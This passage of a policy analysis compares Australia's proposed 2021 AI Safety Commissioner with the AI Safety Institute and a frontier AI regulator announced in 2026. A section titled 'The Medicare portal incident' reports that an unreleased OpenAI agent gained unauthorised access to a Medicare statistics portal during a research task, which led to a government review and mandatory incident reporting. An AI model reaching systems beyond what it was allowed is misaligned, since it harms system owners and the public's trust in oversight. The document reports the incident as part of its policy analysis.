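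The government's response to the Senate committee, tabled more than 16 months after the committee's final report, confirmed the approach of the National AI Plan. Existing laws would remain the foundation for regulating AI, and the AI Safety Institute would help ministers and regulators keep them up to date. The government said the institute "will not be a regulator".

### The AI Safety Institute compared with the 2021 proposal

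The AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year after that. This funding partly addresses a complaint by Sue Keay, director of the UNSW AI Institute, in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, that the national AI plan did not commit to any real investment.

The institute works on what the Australian Government calls upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream risks come from a model's capabilities and from how developers build and train it. The institute tests the most advanced models for these risks, publishes research and works with similar institutes abroad. Downstream harms are the harms to people when somebody uses a system. On these harms, the institute shares information across government and advises regulators on whether AI companies are complying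 with the law. Regulators report gaps in the law to the institute.

The institute's work on downstream harms is close to what the Commission wanted. A regulator looking into a suspicious lending system could presumably ask the institute for technical advice, and a minister could ask it about new risks. But the AI Safety Commissioner's primary role was to train regulators' own staff, which goes further than sharing information with them. The Final Report also did not ask for testing of advanced models, so how closely the institute matches the proposal depends largely on how it divides a fairly small budget between that testing and helping regulators.

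The National AI Centre is largely responsible for guidance to companies, and it published the voluntary *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025. The government describes the centre as supporting industry "to unlock the economic benefits of AI". The Commission had wanted this guidance to come from an office that did not promote AI.

The institute's legal basis is also much weaker than the one the Commission proposed. Neither the plan's safety chapter nor the 2026 response mentions an Act to establish the institute or protect it from ministerial direction. The government promises that the institute's advice will be independent, and the institute's scientists may well give frank advice, but they work for a department that also promotes Australian industry. A minister who disliked their advice could reorganise the institute without asking Parliament, as British ministers did with the Centre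 for Data Ethics and Innovation.

The plan also gives human rights a smaller place than the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted the office to have a legal duty to consider vulnerable and marginalised people. The plan discusses harms to women and First Nations people, and the institute is meant to help uphold legal standards of fairness and transparency, but the description of its mission does not mention human rights. That description lists unions, business and researchers as the groups the institute will consult, and omits the civil society groups that the Commission was keen to include. The institute could still investigate discrimination in welfare or lending, but nothing obliges it to prioritise that work over testing the newest models.

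*Technology* (2026), a fact sheet from the Australian Human Rights Commission, still called for an AI Commissioner but said the government might implement this "to some extent" through the AI Safety Institute. It also continued to ask for mandatory guardrails and properly funded oversight. The Institute seems to provide some of the advice and monitoring that the Commission proposed in 2021, but not the independence it insisted on. Others wanted a body with more power, and in June 2026 Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, asked for an independent regulator called the "Australian AI Safety Commission".

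## The AI safety regulator announced in 2026 compared with the proposal

In April 2026 the government still said that existing laws would be the foundation for regulating AI. Seven months later it announced a new regulator with the power to penalise AI companies. The regulator will have a different job from the proposed AI Safety Commissioner. It will deal with the safety and security of the most advanced models, whereas the Commission worried mainly about how banks, welfare agencies and other organisations use AI to make decisions about people.

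### The AI Standards and the July priorities

The government's policy began to shift in July. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a news summary on the independent MP's website, assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. Charlton divided the work on AI safety between the everyday harm that comes with wider use of AI and frontier risks, which could create entirely new kinds of harm.

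On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to legislate national AI Standards. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, dealt mostly with large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The ministers also promised that companies could not train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. The broadcaster SBS reported that the standards would extend to education and training, workplace rights and productivity. The ministers mentioned safety requirements but did not propose a regulator to enforce them.

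Six ministers followed on 20 July with a list of AI consumer safety priorities. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues said the priorities would help ensure that AI "works better for Australians". Legal scholar Fraser (2026), who welcomed the "renewed energy", said they included a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reforms, safety at work, and consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about a customer to set the price.

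The priority closest to the Commission's concerns was a framework for automated decisions by government agencies. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* reported that the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, would lead this work, while Andrew Leigh, another minister, would examine how consumer law could address AI risks. Rowland's department was already developing the framework in April, before the priorities were announced.

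Parliament then began its own inquiry, with both houses voting on 20 August to establish a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claimed credit for the opposition in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, saying they were pleased that the government had backed "the Opposition's initiative".

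### The Medicare portal incident

In September the government learned that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. Albanese told reporters the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

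The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident, with help from the AI Safety Institute and the government's cyber security agencies. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, describe a model that OpenAI had not publicly released and that was doing an internet research task at the time. Officials had to consider when AI companies should report such incidents, how agencies should share information about them, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The review was also meant to inform the AI Standards.

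The joint committee gave its early advice before the review was public. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, asking the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support a mandatory reporting framework.

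### The announcement of 10 November

Albanese announced the planned AI safety regulator on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that it would enforce new standards on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
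- notify the government rapidly of incidents

White also wrote in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The regulator could enforce "significant penalties" for breaches. The AI Safety Institute, a separate body, would evaluate the models, and the regulator would penalise companies that refused evaluation.

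On the same day, the government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, which broadly means a model doing something its developer did not intend. Albanese's announcement went further and promised a duty to report incidents. The government has committed to less on criminal law, where the review asked agencies to consider options, including criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit that offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

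White described the measures as a response to the June incident. That is probably true of the duty to report, but Charlton was already talking about stronger enforcement two months before the government knew of the breach.

The government has left much about the regulator undecided. Legislation will establish it, but it could be a new independent statutory office or a unit inside a department with powers under the Act. Xinhua did not report the size of the penalties, which department, if any, would house the regulator, or whether a minister could direct it.

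The timing is also uncertain. In July Albanese and colleagues expected the standards to become law early in 2027, whereas Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a bill would enter Parliament by then, which could mean a difference of many months. The joint committee, which delivered its final report in late November, might also influence the bill. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* listed a new safety regulator among the subjects of its more than 40 recommendations. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee supported training advanced models in Australia but wanted conditions on the companies that do it.

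### How the two bodies differ

| | AI Safety Commissioner (proposed 2021) | Planned AI safety regulator (announced 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it oversees | Nobody as an enforcer, but it would monitor agencies and companies that use AI to make decisions | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Which harms | Discrimination and other harm to human rights, especially from AI-informed decision making | Unsafe or insecure models, and incidents they cause |
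| Powers | Training, monitoring, advice and guidance, with a loosely defined power to audit and no fines | Significant penalties for companies that breach their duties |
| Independence | An independent statutory office with its own legislative mandate | Established by legislation, with its independence from ministers still to be settled |
| Human rights mandate | Its main focus, with a duty to consider vulnerable and marginalised people | None reported |
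| Relation to existing regulators | Would train and advise them, and leave enforcement to them | Not yet explained |

The new regulator's powers are closer to those of the "Responsible Innovation Organisation" that the Commission suggested in 2019, which might have set standards and fined companies.

The planned AI safety regulator would probably have no part in the Commission's example of a bank whose automated system turns down women for home loans. Even if the bank had built its system on a model from a frontier AI company, the duties announced in November concern safety and security, and a secure model can still discriminate. An AI Safety Commissioner, on the other hand, could have done little about the Medicare incident. It might have investigated, but it could not have imposed a fine, and OpenAI would have had no duty to notify it.

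### Who now performs the four functions

The proposed AI Safety Commissioner's primary role was to train existing regulators, and this function has the weakest replacement. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would work directly with regulators to keep the uptake of AI safe, which could be very useful to an investigator with a difficult case. But the Commission wanted investigators to learn how AI systems work in their own field, and no body seems to have that as its main task.

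Several bodies share the monitoring. Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the job of evaluating new capabilities and sharing what it finds. Under the new standards, frontier AI companies would also have to report incidents. This would improve on the 2021 proposal in one respect, because the Commission had expected to rely mostly on public sources and companies' goodwill. But the reports would not cover how a bank or a welfare agency uses AI. No body is clearly responsible yet for the public audit of government systems that the Commission wanted, unless Rowland's framework assigns one.

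Ministers now have plenty of policy advice from the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute and the joint committee, which has recommended a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI. The Office of AI is likely to be the most influential because it drafts the standards, but it is also the least like the office proposed in 2021. Its staff work in the prime minister's department, and Albanese and colleagues wanted the standards to "speed up approvals" and help the economy grow as well as protect Australians.

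Companies get guidance mainly from the National AI Centre. The AI Safety Institute also offers guidance to the public and private sectors. The Commission still seems the best source of guidance on discrimination.

The planned AI safety regulator would contribute to one of the four functions, monitoring, and only for frontier AI companies. The AI Safety Institute contributes to all four.

### Has the government accepted the Commission's argument?

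One could read the November announcement as a belated admission that Australia needs a dedicated AI body. After years of relying on existing regulators, the government has decided they are not enough, at least for frontier AI companies. It also plans to give the new body a basis in legislation, which the AI Safety Institute appears to lack. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) had already called the prime minister's July speech a significant shift.

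However, the government accepted a different need from the one the Commission described. In 2021 the Commission thought regulators mostly had the legal powers they needed but lacked the expertise to apply them to AI. In September, by contrast, the government had a new institute staffed by AI specialists, but it learned of the breach months late, and it was unclear what action the law allowed against the company. Information Age reported that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Some Australian AI experts had called for the company to be prosecuted.

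The creation of the AI Safety Institute, which gave regulators a central place to ask for technical help, comes closest to a belated acceptance of the 2021 argument. But the government may not have got the idea from the Commission. Other countries already had AI safety institutes that it could copy, and the November announcement, as Xinhua reported it, contained no reference to the 2021 proposal.

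### Is it the kind of regulator the Commission advised against?

On a less favourable reading, the government plans to build the kind of regulator the Commission warned about, and has left AI-informed decision making to others.

The first part has some merit. The Commission preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, but the planned AI safety regulator would impose duties on companies because of the models they develop, whatever their customers do with them. The Commission's concern about drafting also applies, because "frontier" is hardly more precise than "AI". Parliament will have to decide which companies count, and a model that is among the most advanced in 2027 may look ordinary two years later.

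The Commission mostly objected to a single body regulating every use of AI, whereas the regulator announced in 2026 would oversee a small group of companies. ASIC would still regulate bank lending. The Commission's position had also changed by 2024, when it welcomed the idea of a regulator alongside the office it wanted.

The Medicare incident also poses a problem for the Commission's 2021 argument for relying on existing regulators. That approach works well when a bank or an agency uses AI in a field that already has a regulator. In this case, the developer's own unreleased model did something it was not supposed to do, and it is hard to say which sector's regulator should have overseen it. Imposing duties on the developer is a reasonable way to address that gap, and would not prevent regulation of AI's uses as well.

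The second part of this reading is more convincing. Different institutions will now handle the two categories Charlton distinguished, everyday harms and frontier risks. Frontier risks will have a regulator backed by penalties, while several ministers and the existing regulators will share responsibility for everyday harms. The Commission would not have objected to existing regulators keeping their work, but it wanted them to have expert help, and the new arrangements could leave them with less of it. The AI Safety Institute has a fairly small budget and will have to evaluate models for a regime backed by significant penalties. Unless it gets more money, a regulator that asks for help with a suspicious lending system may have to wait.

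The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a similar concern about the new regime. It asked the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society's members would presumably benefit from the extra jobs, but the question is fair. If specialists are scarce, the new regulator and the institute will compete for them with ASIC, the privacy regulator and the other bodies that the AI Safety Commissioner was supposed to help.
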